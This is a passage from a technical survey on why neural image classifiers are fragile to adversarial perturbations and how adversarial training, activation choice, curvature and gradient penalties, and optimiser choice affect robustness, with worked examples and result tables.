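The objective still favours small weights, but only among networks that are correct throughout the allowed set. In the example with 10,000 perpendicular inputs, the fragile network, which has no biases, gives a wrong answer at an ℓ2 distance of 2.83. No scaling of its weights can satisfy the constraints at that radius, so small weights no longer give it an advantage. The network with biases of −1 can satisfy them, after suitable scaling, at every radius below 50.

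The theorem assumes that the adversarial loss goes to zero, so it does not guarantee that training will succeed. Shaeiri and colleagues' networks failed at large radii even though robust weights existed. The theorem also assumes that scaling the weights leaves every example's perturbation unchanged. If the attack is approximate, the margin applies only to the examples that attack produces. A network trained on FGSM examples can have a large margin on them and zero accuracy under PGD.

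### The optimiser's own geometry

Many boundaries may be robust on the training data, and the optimiser affects which one adversarial training reaches. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues studied this for the steepest descent family of algorithms in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024). At each step, these algorithms change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for the size of the change, and they differ in the norm they use to measure that size. The ℓ2 norm gives ordinary gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient. The ℓ∞ norm gives sign descent, which changes all the weights by the same amount.

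For a linear classifier, each algorithm converges to the smallest weights, in its own norm, that give every example a score of at least 1 under attack. Applied to the linear example, this result gives the following ℓ∞ distances from the data to the boundary:

| Algorithm | Clean data | ℓ∞ attacks at 0.1 | ℓ∞ attacks at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.24 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Coordinate descent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
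| Sign descent | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1 |

Coordinate descent finds the robust boundary without any adversarial examples, because the first coordinate always has the largest gradient. Sign descent gives all 101 coordinates the same weight until the attack is large enough to cancel the small ones. At an attack radius of 0.25, the three algorithms find the same boundary. Tsilivis and colleagues prove more generally that the choice of norm stops mattering when the attack radius ε reaches the largest value a linear classifier can withstand.

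The parameterisation can have a similar effect. If we write each weight of a linear classifier as u² − v² and run gradient descent on u and v, the classifier can still represent the same boundaries. But the smallest possible u² + v² for a given weight is the weight's absolute value, so a bias towards small u and v becomes a bias towards weights with a small ℓ1 norm. The guarantee again covers only KKT points, which may not be the best solution.

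Tsilivis and colleagues compared coordinate descent and gradient descent in simulations with linear classifiers. When the labels depended on many coordinates, the two algorithms generalised about equally well after standard training, but after adversarial training with few examples, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test data was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. Gradient descent can still do better than coordinate descent when the labels depend on many coordinates but only a few coordinates of each example are nonzero.

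Tsilivis and colleagues then compared gradient descent with sign descent on ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to distinguish the digits 2 and 7 in MNIST. The choice of algorithm made little difference in standard training. In adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, both algorithms reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent's robust accuracy on test images was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three runs. For convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent was better, and its advantage grew with the radius and shrank with more training images. We therefore cannot use the theory for linear classifiers to choose an optimiser for a deep network.

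## Are non-robust features learned faster, and how does adversarial training stop them?

The margin theorems assume that training continues indefinitely, but real networks become fragile long before then, so the order in which they learn features may matter more than the final margin. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study this order in a model of images where each class has one robust and one non-robust feature. They argue that under standard training, a network learns the non-robust features and very little of the robust ones, while under adversarial training, it stops learning the non-robust features early and goes on to learn the robust ones.

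### Strong and weak patches

Each image in the model consists of P patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. Every class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v, both directions in the space of patches. A few patches of an image contain u at strength α, the others contain v at strength β, and all contain Gaussian noise. The strength α is much greater than the ℓ∞ attack radius ε, while β is no greater than ε. In a picture of a cat, for example, the ears stand out but fill only a few patches, while a faint texture runs through many of the others.

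Li and Li assume that the weak features are numerous enough that β³ summed over the weak patches is much larger than α³ summed over the strong ones. Each feature lies along its own coordinate, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε at once.

The classifier is a two-layer convolutional network. Each class i has m filters, and the network applies each filter to every patch and adds up the results:

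Fᵢ(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ σ(wᵢᵣ · xₚ)

The activation σ is a smoothed ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, curved for small positive ones and linear for larger ones. In Li and Li's simulation, σ(t) is t³/3 for t between 0 and 1, and t − 2/3 above that.

One filter per class is enough to fit the clean data in two ways. If each class's filter is that class's v times a large number γ, the clean loss is close to zero. But an attacker can replace v in every weak patch with another class's v at strength ε, so the network misclassifies nearly every attacked image. If the filters are multiples of u instead, the clean loss is again close to zero, and the attacker is too weak to erase u. Li and Li conclude that the clean loss has both robust and non-robust global minima.

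Their two main theorems cover gradient descent from small random weights when d is very large. After a number of steps polynomial in d, standard training produces a network that classifies nearly all new images correctly, even if we erase u from them. A perturbation built only from the v features, without knowledge of the weights, almost always makes this network misclassify. Adversarial training produces a network that still classifies correctly if we erase v. According to the theorem, it also classifies all training images and nearly all new ones correctly under every allowed perturbation.

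### The race during standard training

We can work through the start of the simulation by hand. It has two classes, one strong patch with α = 2 and fifteen weak patches with β = 1. Let A be the weight of one of a class's filters along u, and B the weight of another along v. The slope of σ at t is t², so a patch of strength s pushes its weight up by s · (sA)² = s³A². With one strong patch and fifteen weak ones, each step is

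A ← A + c · 8 · A²

B ← B + c · 15 · B²

The factor c is the same in both lines. It contains the learning rate and the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class, so it shrinks as the network becomes confident.

Each class has 100 filters, whose weights start at random with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest of 100 such weights is typically about 0.025, so let A and B both start there. For small steps, 1/A falls by 8 whenever 1/B falls by 15. By the time B reaches 1, 1/B has fallen from 40 to 1, so 1/A has fallen by 20.8, to 19.2. A is then 0.052, roughly double its starting value, while B has grown fortyfold.

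At that point the weak patches add 15 × 1/3 = 5 to the right class's score, and the strong patch adds about 0.0004. A lead of 5 makes the network more than 99% confident, so c is about 75 times smaller than at the start. Almost no gradient is left to strengthen the robust feature, because the non-robust one has already removed the errors.

In the linear example with data points z and −z, each small coordinate has its own weight, which grows more slowly than the first weight. A convolutional network instead applies one filter to all fifteen weak patches, so their gradient contributions add up in a single weight. Sharing weights therefore lets the network learn a widespread feature quickly.

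### How the attack stops the weak feature

For adversarial training, Li and Li use an attack that takes one gradient step to lower the correct class's score and then clips the change to ε. In the simulation, ε is 1.2 and the step size is 1,000. For a filter with weight B, the gradient of the score along v is B³, so the attack removes 1,000 × B³ from each weak patch. When B is 0.025, this is only 0.016, and training proceeds much as it would on clean images. When B reaches 0.1, the attack removes exactly 1, which is everything the patch contained, so the weak patches stop increasing B.

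The attacker can take at most 1.2 from the strong patch, which leaves 0.8. This reduces the push on A from 8A² to 0.8³A², or about 0.5A², so the robust feature keeps growing, but about sixteen times more slowly than on clean images for the same c. The factor c also stays near its initial value. At B = 0.1, the weak patches of a clean image give the right class a lead of only 15 × 0.001/3 = 0.005, so the network still assigns the classes nearly equal probabilities. Under standard training, the network would soon have used v to classify the images correctly, which would have removed the errors that make u grow. The attack preserves those errors.

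In Li and Li's simulation of adversarial training, the network mainly learns the non-robust feature v until around epoch 150. By then it has perfect clean accuracy, which requires only a tiny lead for the correct class, but its accuracy under PGD attack is still zero. After that, v grows much less, while the robust feature u and the accuracy under PGD start to rise. With standard training, v dominates throughout.

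### Tests on real images

Researchers can't directly identify u and v in a photograph, so Li and Li adapted Ilyas and colleagues' method of rebuilding images from a network's last hidden layer. They used a standard network to make a "non-robust" version of each dataset and an adversarially trained one to make a "robust" version. They then trained new networks on the ordinary images and measured the networks' accuracy on both versions. They used a ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 on MNIST, and a wide ResNet with a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

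| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | On "non-robust" images | On "robust" images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.56% | 0.04% | 88.11% | 44.61% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 99.41% | 94.43% | 39.49% | 69.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 95.74% | 0.00% | 91.79% | 61.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.28% | 45.13% | 10.88% | 67.88% |
| SVHN | Standard | 96.84% | 0.16% | 73.91% | 65.38% |
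| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.99% | 58.55% | 35.50% | 77.04% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on the "non-robust" images and raises it on the "robust" ones in all three datasets, as the theory predicts, but the sizes of the changes fit the theory less well. On CIFAR-10, the standard network already classifies 61% of the "robust" images correctly, whereas in the theory standard training leaves the robust features almost unlearned. Adversarial training adds less than 7 percentage points to that 61%. The larger change is on the "non-robust" images, where accuracy falls almost to chance.

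The labels "robust" and "non-robust" also depend on the networks that made the images. An image rebuilt from a standard network contains whatever features standard networks use, which may include some robust ones, so we would expect another standard network to do well on it. The final accuracies also don't measure how fast each kind of feature is learned. Li and Li tracked both accuracies during training, but they describe a switch from one kind of feature to the other only in the synthetic data.

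In another experiment, they perturbed CIFAR-10 images by up to 8/255 so that a reference network's last hidden layer responded as it would to an image of another class. They then tested these perturbations on a separate standard network. The attacks produced the target class 54% to 80% of the time when the reference network was standard, depending on the pair of classes, but at most about 11% of the time when it was robust. (The 11% is from the table of results. The accompanying text gives different figures, but none above about 15%.) Li and Li infer that adversarial examples come mostly from non-robust features. However, an adversarially trained network's responses are hard to change, so perturbations that target it may just be weaker.

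### How much do the assumptions supply?

If we cut the number of weak patches from fifteen to seven, the pushes become 8A² and 7B², and the robust feature is learned faster. The weak feature is still just as fragile, since the attacker can still cancel it. In this model, a feature's learning speed depends on the sum of its cubed strengths, and the non-robust features are learned faster because they are assumed to be dense, appearing in many patches. If a strong feature fills one patch and is c times as strong as the weak one, the weak one needs more than c³ patches to be learned faster from an equal start. A CIFAR-10 image divides into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so c would have to be below 4. Li and Li support the density assumption with examples such as the cat's ears, but measurements of real patches would make it much more convincing.

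The strong feature's advantage is also less decisive with seven weak patches. The weak feature is still learned first if its best filter starts with a weight more than 8/7 of the strong one's, which will happen fairly often by chance. Even from an equal start, the weak feature can catch up. When A reaches 0.5, B is about 0.15, but the strong patch's response then enters the straight part of σ, where the push on A stays at 2 while the push on B keeps rising towards 7. By the time B reaches 1, A is about 2.1. If both classes have these weights, an attacker who swaps v in the seven weak patches and leaves the strong patch alone gives the wrong class a score of 3.7, against 3.6 for the right one. The theorem avoids this outcome because it concerns very large d, where the starting weights are so small that only the feature with the early lead is learned.

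The radius of ε = 1.2 also limits robust accuracy on this data to at most 50%. Two images of different classes with the same noise differ by at most 2 in any coordinate, so the point halfway between them is within 1 of both. The attacker can move either image to that point, and a classifier can't label it correctly for both. If accuracy under PGD were higher than 50%, PGD would have missed a successful attack.

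Smaller radii do not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can also add another class's u, at strength ε, to all P patches. Suppose n patches are strong and every filter is γu. The correct class then scores about γn(α − ε) and the other class scores γPε, so robustness requires α/ε to be greater than 1 + P/n. The density assumption requires (α/β)³ to be less than P/n. Since β is at most ε, these two conditions cannot both hold. Li and Li's proof holds P constant and takes α to be much larger than ε, which makes the classifier robust but contradicts the density assumption. Their mechanism still works against attacks that only weaken the correct class's features, like the one they use in training.

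Li and Li's network has no biases, but a bias would help here. If α is more than twice ε, a unit with a threshold between ε and α − ε would ignore a feature that the attacker had added but still respond to a genuine one that the attacker had weakened. Real features are also unlikely to be perpendicular, so learning one would affect the others. Li and Li name deeper networks and multi-step attacks, such as PGD, as the next things to analyse.

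### Feature purification

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) gives a different account of what adversarial training changes. In its model, inputs are combinations of d perpendicular directions, called dictionary words. Only about k words appear in any one input, where k is less than √d. Each word can appear with a positive or negative amount, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of these amounts, in which all the words count about equally.

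The network has two layers, with a bias in every hidden unit. During standard training, each unit comes to specialise in a few words but also picks up a small amount of every other word. Allen-Zhu and Li call these small amounts a dense mixture. They arise because each gradient step adds whatever correlates with the label on average, and every word correlates with it a little.

A numerical example shows why the mixture is harmless on clean inputs but dangerous under attack. Suppose there are a million words and each input contains 400 of them, each in an amount of 0.05 or −0.05, so the input has an ℓ2 length of 1. Each unit has a weight of 1 on its own word and 0.0004 on every other word, with signs that agree with the label, and outputs zero when its response is smaller than 0.025.

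- On a clean input, the positive and negative contributions to the mixture mostly cancel, and it changes a unit's response by about 0.0004. The 400 active units together give a score of around 0.5.
- An attacker shifts all one million words by 0.00005 against the label. This perturbation has a length of only 0.05, but it moves every unit's response by 0.0004 × 0.00005 × 1,000,000 = 0.02. Over 400 active units, the score changes by 8.
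- Without the mixtures, the same perturbation would change the score by only 0.02.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training gives near-perfect clean accuracy but near-zero robust accuracy at ℓ2 radii a little below 1/√k. This holds even with weight decay and unlimited training data, so overfitting does not explain the low robust accuracy. Further training on one-step adversarial examples removes the mixtures and gives near-perfect robust accuracy against any perturbation of the same radius. A linear classifier cannot achieve this robustness because it cannot ignore small responses. An attack of length about 1/√d, or 0.001 in the example, can fool it.

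Allen-Zhu and Li claim that adversarial training mostly cleans the features that standard training has already found, and neither learns new robust features nor removes whole non-robust ones. They tested this on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and on a ResNet-34, both with CIFAR-10. For each unit, they measured the cosine of the angle between its weights before and after adversarial training. If the claim is right, this cosine should be at least about 0.8 for most units, while the cosine between a unit's trained weights and its random starting weights should be at most about 0.2. They report that both networks follow this pattern.

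A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, so the change may not be that small. The adversarial training began from the standard network's weights, which makes a high similarity more likely. Allen-Zhu and Li chose this starting point because the units of separately trained networks need not correspond. They note that adversarial training works about equally well from standard and random weights. They expect that it would avoid learning the mixtures at all if it started from random weights.

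The CIFAR-10 results in Li and Li's table arguably fit purification better than their own theory, because adversarial training mainly changed accuracy on the "non-robust" images.

### Simplicity bias

Networks may also rely on some features over others because they are simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* measures a feature's simplicity by how few flat pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. One of its artificial datasets has 50 coordinates, each of which is enough to predict the label perfectly. The first coordinate needs only one flat piece, since it lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

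Shuffling the values of a coordinate between inputs shows whether a trained network uses it. In one experiment, shuffling the first coordinate reduced the network to chance accuracy, while shuffling the other 49 made almost no difference. Networks trained on pictures with an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with zeros paired with cars and ones with trucks, similarly relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. Networks relied on the simplest feature even in a dataset where noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the other features allowed 100%.

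This makes a network fragile because it relies on too few features. An input whose first coordinate is 0.1 lies only 0.1 from the boundary, and a boundary that also used the other coordinates could be farther away. The paper contrasts this with large-margin theory, since a maximum-margin classifier would use all the features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general definition of features and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

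A preference for simple features cannot explain whether a network learns u or v faster, because one flat piece is enough for either. It also predicts fragility only if the simplest feature happens to be fragile, so standard training on a dataset whose simplest feature was robust should produce robust networks.

The dense mixtures make a network fragile for the opposite reason, because each unit responds to too many directions. If simplicity bias were the main cause of fragility, successful adversarial training should make networks use more features. But it made Tsipras and colleagues' linear classifiers for MNIST use fewer, by dropping pixels that were weakly correlated with the label. Adversarial training at small radii also failed to correct the bias on the artificial data with bands.

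### Adversarial training as a changing penalty

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, preprint, July 2026) describes the whole course of training exactly, but for much simpler models. The prediction depends on a single weighted sum w·x, the inputs come from one or two Gaussian classes, and training uses each example once. In high dimensions, the randomness in the loss averages out, and a system of differential equations predicts the learning curve.

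Sabelli's clearest result is for least squares with one Gaussian class. The model tries to predict a number, and r is its error on an example x. An ℓ2 attacker can change the prediction by up to ε‖w‖, so the worst squared loss is ½(|r| + ε‖w‖)². Its gradient with respect to the weights is

(1 + ε‖w‖/|r|) · r x + (ε|r|/‖w‖ + ε²) · w

The first term is the ordinary gradient r x with a larger learning rate, and the second is a penalty that shrinks the weights. The learning rate and the penalty both change during training. With ‖w‖ = 1 and ε = 0.1, an error of 0.5 multiplies the learning rate by 1.2 and gives a penalty of 0.06, while an error of 0.01 multiplies the learning rate by 11 and gives a penalty of 0.011. Sabelli shows that the same equivalence holds, up to constants, for the loss over the whole of training. Sabelli also shows that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress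 towards the best weights, although one does for ordinary least squares without noise.

If training converges, it ends at the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a fixed penalty on the squared weights. The penalty multiplies the weight in each independent direction by v/(v + ρ), where v is the variance of the data in that direction and ρ is the penalty's size. With ρ = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%. In this setting, adversarial training therefore suppresses weak features without any competition between hidden units.

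In ordinary least squares, gradient descent learns strong features before weak ones, the reverse of the order in the patch model, because it learns each direction at a rate proportional to its variance. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 steps remove more than 99% of the error in a direction with variance 1, but only about 5% in one with variance 0.01. Mickisch and colleagues observed that the boundary moved sharply away from the data in the first epoch and then came closer. This would fit learning strong features first, though distances alone cannot show which features a network was using. Sabelli's models have no hidden layer, so they cannot learn features of their own. Whether a network learns non-robust features faster thus depends on how it combines them as well as on how strong they are.

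### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The race, the dense mixtures and the margin theorems all imply that gradient descent can end in a fragile network even though a robust one would fit the clean data equally well. The dense-mixture explanation and the margin theorems even predict nearly the same attack. Vardi and colleagues perturb an input along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With many training inputs from Allen-Zhu and Li's data model, that sum points roughly along the dense mixture, so we could not tell from a successful attack in this direction which of the two explanations is right.

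Varying the number of weak patches could distinguish the race account from the margin account. Suppose a network with an ordinary ReLU sees one strong, robust patch of strength 2 and n weak, non-robust patches of strength 1. Its score is 2A + nB, where A and B are the weights on the strong and weak features. The smallest weights that reach a given score have B/A = n/2, so maximizing the margin gives the weak feature more weight when n > 2. In the cubic race, the weak feature leads only when n > 8. At n = 7, the robust feature should therefore lead early in training and the non-robust feature should lead at the end.

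The two accounts might both be right about this network, at different times. If we continue the earlier calculation for seven patches, B overtakes A only after tens of millions of steps, because the updates become tiny once the network's predictions are confident. An experiment would need to speed up this late stage, for example by normalising the gradient as Nacson and colleagues did. If ordinary training stops long before B overtakes A, the early stage better predicts what practitioners will see.

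To distinguish the race explanation from purification, we could take a standard network, continue training it adversarially and measure the angle through which each filter turns. In the patch model, either a filter has to turn from v towards the perpendicular direction u, or another filter has to take over. Under purification, most filters should keep roughly their old direction. The cosines that Allen-Zhu and Li report favour purification, but the experiment should also include networks trained adversarially from random weights, with their units matched by what they respond to.

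A more direct test, with no further training, would be to take a standard network trained on artificial data with known features, subtract the non-robust part from each filter, and measure robust accuracy. If the purification explanation is right, the resulting network should resist attacks, because it had already learned the robust features. If the race explanation is right, the network should hardly be able to classify even clean images after the subtraction.

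## Can a network become robust without training on adversarial examples?

If changing one part of standard training makes a network robust, that part probably helps explain why standard training produces fragile networks. Standard training on images rebuilt from a robust network gives moderate robustness, but that robust network must first be adversarially trained. Random noise adds little robustness. Researchers have also kept the ordinary images and changed the activation function, the loss or the optimiser.

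### A different activation function

Frei and colleagues proved that gradient descent makes two-layer ReLU networks fragile on data with many clusters. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness*, Min and Vidal kept essentially the same data and training method but replaced the ReLU. Their data has K clusters in D dimensions, with exactly perpendicular centres of length 1 and noise of variance α²/D in every coordinate. Training uses each input's label but not its cluster.

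The new activation is called a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. A unit with weights w outputs

ReLU(w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

When p = 1, this activation is the ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, it equals the ReLU's output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. A larger p therefore weakens a unit's response to inputs that are poorly aligned with its weights.

Min and Vidal's theorem compares two classifiers. One has ReLU units that point along the average of each class's centres, and the other has pReLU units, with p of at least 2, that each point at one centre. Both are accurate on clean data when D is large enough. An ℓ2 perturbation slightly longer than 1/√K causes the ReLU classifier to misclassify nearly every input, while the pReLU classifier withstands perturbations of almost √2/2 (about 0.71), however many clusters there are.

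A calculation with 100 noiseless clusters, 50 in each class, shows what each change contributes. The third column gives the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a score of 1 or −1 at every cluster centre.

| Units point at | Activation | Sum of squared weights | ℓ2 distance from a centre to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | ReLU | 28 | 0.10 |
| Single centres | ReLU | 200 | 0.14 |
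| Class averages | pReLU, p = 3 | 1,414 | 0.10 |
| Single centres | pReLU, p = 3 | 200 | 0.71 |

Robustness here requires both pointing each ReLU unit at a single centre and cubing its output. Pointing units at single centres hardly helps on its own, because an attacker can slightly activate all 50 units of the other class, and their outputs add up. Cubing makes such small outputs negligible, since 0.01 becomes 0.000001. But cubing does not help if the units point at class averages, because the boundary is still where an input matches the two averages equally well.

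The activation also affects which directions the units learn. If the weights start out tiny, the units turn before they grow. A unit turns towards the centres of its own class that activate it, and the pull of each centre is proportional to c^(p−1), where c is the cosine between the centre and the unit's weights. Suppose a unit has cosines of 0.3 and 0.2 with two centres. With p = 1 the pulls are equal, so the smaller cosine grows proportionally faster and the unit ends up between the two centres. With p = 3 the ratio of the pulls is 9 to 4, larger than the cosines' ratio of 3 to 2, so the cosines' ratio increases until the unit points at the nearer centre. With p = 2 the cosines' ratio does not change.

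The sums of squared weights are also equal at p = 2. Below p = 2, class averages need smaller weights than single centres, and above it they need larger ones. The preference for large margins and the early turning of the units therefore favour the same classifier, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

Min and Vidal only conjectured in 2024 that training reaches these classifiers. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proved the ReLU half of the conjecture for networks with a fixed second layer. Min and Vidal proved the other half, for p greater than 2, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025). They also showed that no classifier can reliably withstand perturbations of √2/2, because centres of opposite classes are √2 apart. The trained network is therefore nearly as robust as possible.

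The proof assumes squared loss and very small starting weights that already point clearly towards particular centres. Random weights in high dimensions do not point clearly enough, although in experiments they still led to the robust classifier. The size of the starting weights matters, because large random weights can leave the network sensitive to directions in which the data hardly vary.

In simulations with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a pReLU network with p = 3 came close to the limit. Two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a tanh network and a linear classifier all stayed fragile. Changing the activation or adding layers is therefore not enough by itself.

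The 2024 experiments also included real images. Networks with 500 hidden units learned to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, a task in which each digit is a natural cluster within its class. Robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ version of PGD rose with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ReLUs. However, the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. Larger values of p also made networks more robust when they classified features from a pretrained ResNet. None of these experiments showed that a deep pReLU network trained on ordinary photographs comes close to the robustness of an adversarially trained one.

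### Penalising curvature

Another approach is to keep the architecture and add a penalty to the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, started from a comparison of networks before and after a few epochs of adversarial training. Before it, a CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD, at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. Afterwards the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. One step had become almost as effective as twenty, which suggests that the loss was now nearly linear around each image. Direct measurements confirmed that its curvature had fallen sharply. (This is the curvature of the loss as the input changes, not the curvature of the decision boundary that Paiton and colleagues measured.)

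To see why curvature matters, suppose the loss has slope g at an image and has to rise by c before the network makes an error. If the loss curves upwards by at most ν in any direction, and a quadratic approximation holds, the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that causes an error has a length of at least

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With slope g = 1 and c = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 when the loss is linear and 0.25 when the curvature ν is 8. The bound also depends on the slope, so low curvature alone cannot explain robustness. In the linear example with data points z and −z, the score has no curvature, yet the classifier with weights z is fragile at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25.

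Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this idea into a method called CURE, which adds the penalty

γ · ‖∇ₓL(x + hu) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here u is the sign of the input gradient scaled to length 1, h is a small step and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is linear between the two points, the gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. The method computes a gradient at an image perturbed in the FGSM direction, but it never minimises the loss on a perturbed image.

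The networks first had standard training, then 20 more epochs of training with CURE. The CIFAR-10 results below are for a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Network and test images | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
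| Wide ResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The wide network's accuracy fell only to 41.1% under 100 steps of PGD. It was 44.5% under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from loss values instead of using the network's own gradients. Severe gradient masking is therefore unlikely, but these tests are weaker than AutoAttack, which did not exist yet.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is the main reason adversarial training works. But their experiment doesn't isolate curvature very well, because a network can also lower the penalty by making both gradients small.

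### Penalising the input gradient

It is simpler to penalise the gradient itself. If the loss is roughly linear within the ℓ∞ box, the worst perturbation raises it by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Adding this amount to the clean loss gives an approximation of the adversarial loss that needs no perturbed images:

L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

With this approximation, a classifier can lower its penalised loss by becoming more confident, without becoming robust. In the linear example, the input gradient has an ℓ1 norm of q‖w‖₁, where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. A confident classifier has a tiny q, so its loss is flat near the data even if the boundary is close. At ε = 0.25, the penalised loss is 0.04 for the weights z and 0.0005 for the weights 2z, and it goes to zero as the weights grow. The true adversarial loss of these classifiers never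 drops below 0.69.

The penalty does help early in training. If we start from zero weights and take very small steps, it keeps the 100 small weights at zero, just as the attack does, until the score at z reaches about 1.3. As the classifier becomes more confident than that, the penalty loses its effect, so the small weights begin to grow and the direction of the weights slowly returns to that of z.

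We therefore need strong attacks to judge these methods. Finlay and Oberman claimed in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) that a gradient penalty could compete with adversarial training, and they trained ImageNet networks this way in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Later results on large datasets were mixed.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested the penalty with AutoAttack. They used a Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, and started with weights from standard training. They weighted the penalty 1.5 times as heavily as the clean loss. The robust accuracies below are for ImageNet at three ℓ∞ radii.

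| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 3 steps of PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so these networks' robustness did not come only from the loophole. Each training step took 63% as long as in adversarial training. The penalty falls further behind adversarial training as the radius grows, as we would expect from a linear approximation. However, the adversarially trained network also had the benefit of training at 4/255.

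Earlier attempts may have failed because they used ReLUs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GELUs, which have a similar shape but no kink. With the gradient penalty, the ReLU network reached 16.94% clean accuracy and 6.82% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the GELU network reached 60.34% and 30.00%. With adversarial training, the choice hardly mattered, since the two networks reached 31.60% and 32.64% under AutoAttack.

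The ReLU network could evidently represent a much more robust boundary than the one it learned with the penalty, so the optimisation failed. To reduce the penalty, training has to differentiate the input gradient, which jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off. The derivative doesn't reflect these jumps, so a step that should lower the penalty may raise it. Even the smooth networks needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a small initial learning rate to avoid a collapse in accuracy.

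Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried a penalty that does not depend on the size of the gradient and is lower when the gradient is concentrated on the edges in an image. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 rose from zero to 35.02%, with a clean accuracy of 76.80%. This supports the idea that robustness depends partly on which patterns a network uses. It is better evidence than the maps of influential pixels discussed earlier, because the researchers changed the gradients and robustness increased as a result.

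### The choice of optimiser

The optimiser can affect robustness even when the data, architecture and loss stay the same. Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam and RMSProp, which adjust the step size for each weight. On seven datasets, the three gave similar clean accuracy, but the SGD networks were always the most robust. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over Gaussian noise, ℓ2 attacks and ℓ∞ attacks, was 63.21% with SGD, 57.71% with Adam and 56.47% with RMSProp. On Caltech101, the gap between SGD and Adam was 16 percentage points.

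These figures include random noise, and Ma and colleagues chose the size of the perturbations separately for each dataset. We therefore can't compare 63% with the robust accuracies at 8/255 above, where networks with standard training scored zero.

Their explanation is based on the fact that images consist mostly of gradual changes in brightness, with very little fine, high-frequency detail. Removing more than half of the frequency components from the training images hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test images, so the loss on clean images depends little on how a network responds to these components. Low-frequency noise harmed all the networks about equally, but high-frequency noise harmed the networks trained with Adam and RMSProp more than the others.

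In a linear model, if the data never vary in some direction, gradient descent never changes the weights in that direction, so they keep their random starting values. Sign descent, which Ma and colleagues use as a simplified version of Adam, can add weight in that direction. In a three-dimensional simulation, the worst-case ℓ2 loss was about 15% higher with sign descent than with gradient descent. In the linear example, sign descent also puts the boundary slightly closer to the data than gradient descent, in both the ℓ2 norm (2.09 compared with 2.24) and the ℓ∞ norm.

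For deep networks, Ma and colleagues multiplied bounds on the steepness of each layer. Networks trained with SGD had the smallest product on every dataset, but the product predicts robustness poorly. On CIFAR-100 it was 40.41 for SGD and 41.87 for Adam, yet their averaged accuracies differed by more than 10 percentage points.

*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) constructs a learning problem on which SGD provably finds a more robust solution than adaptive methods do, in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. SGD's advantage does not extend to all data and algorithms, since in the linear example coordinate descent finds the robust ℓ∞ boundary and ordinary gradient descent does not.

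### What the alternatives imply for the explanations

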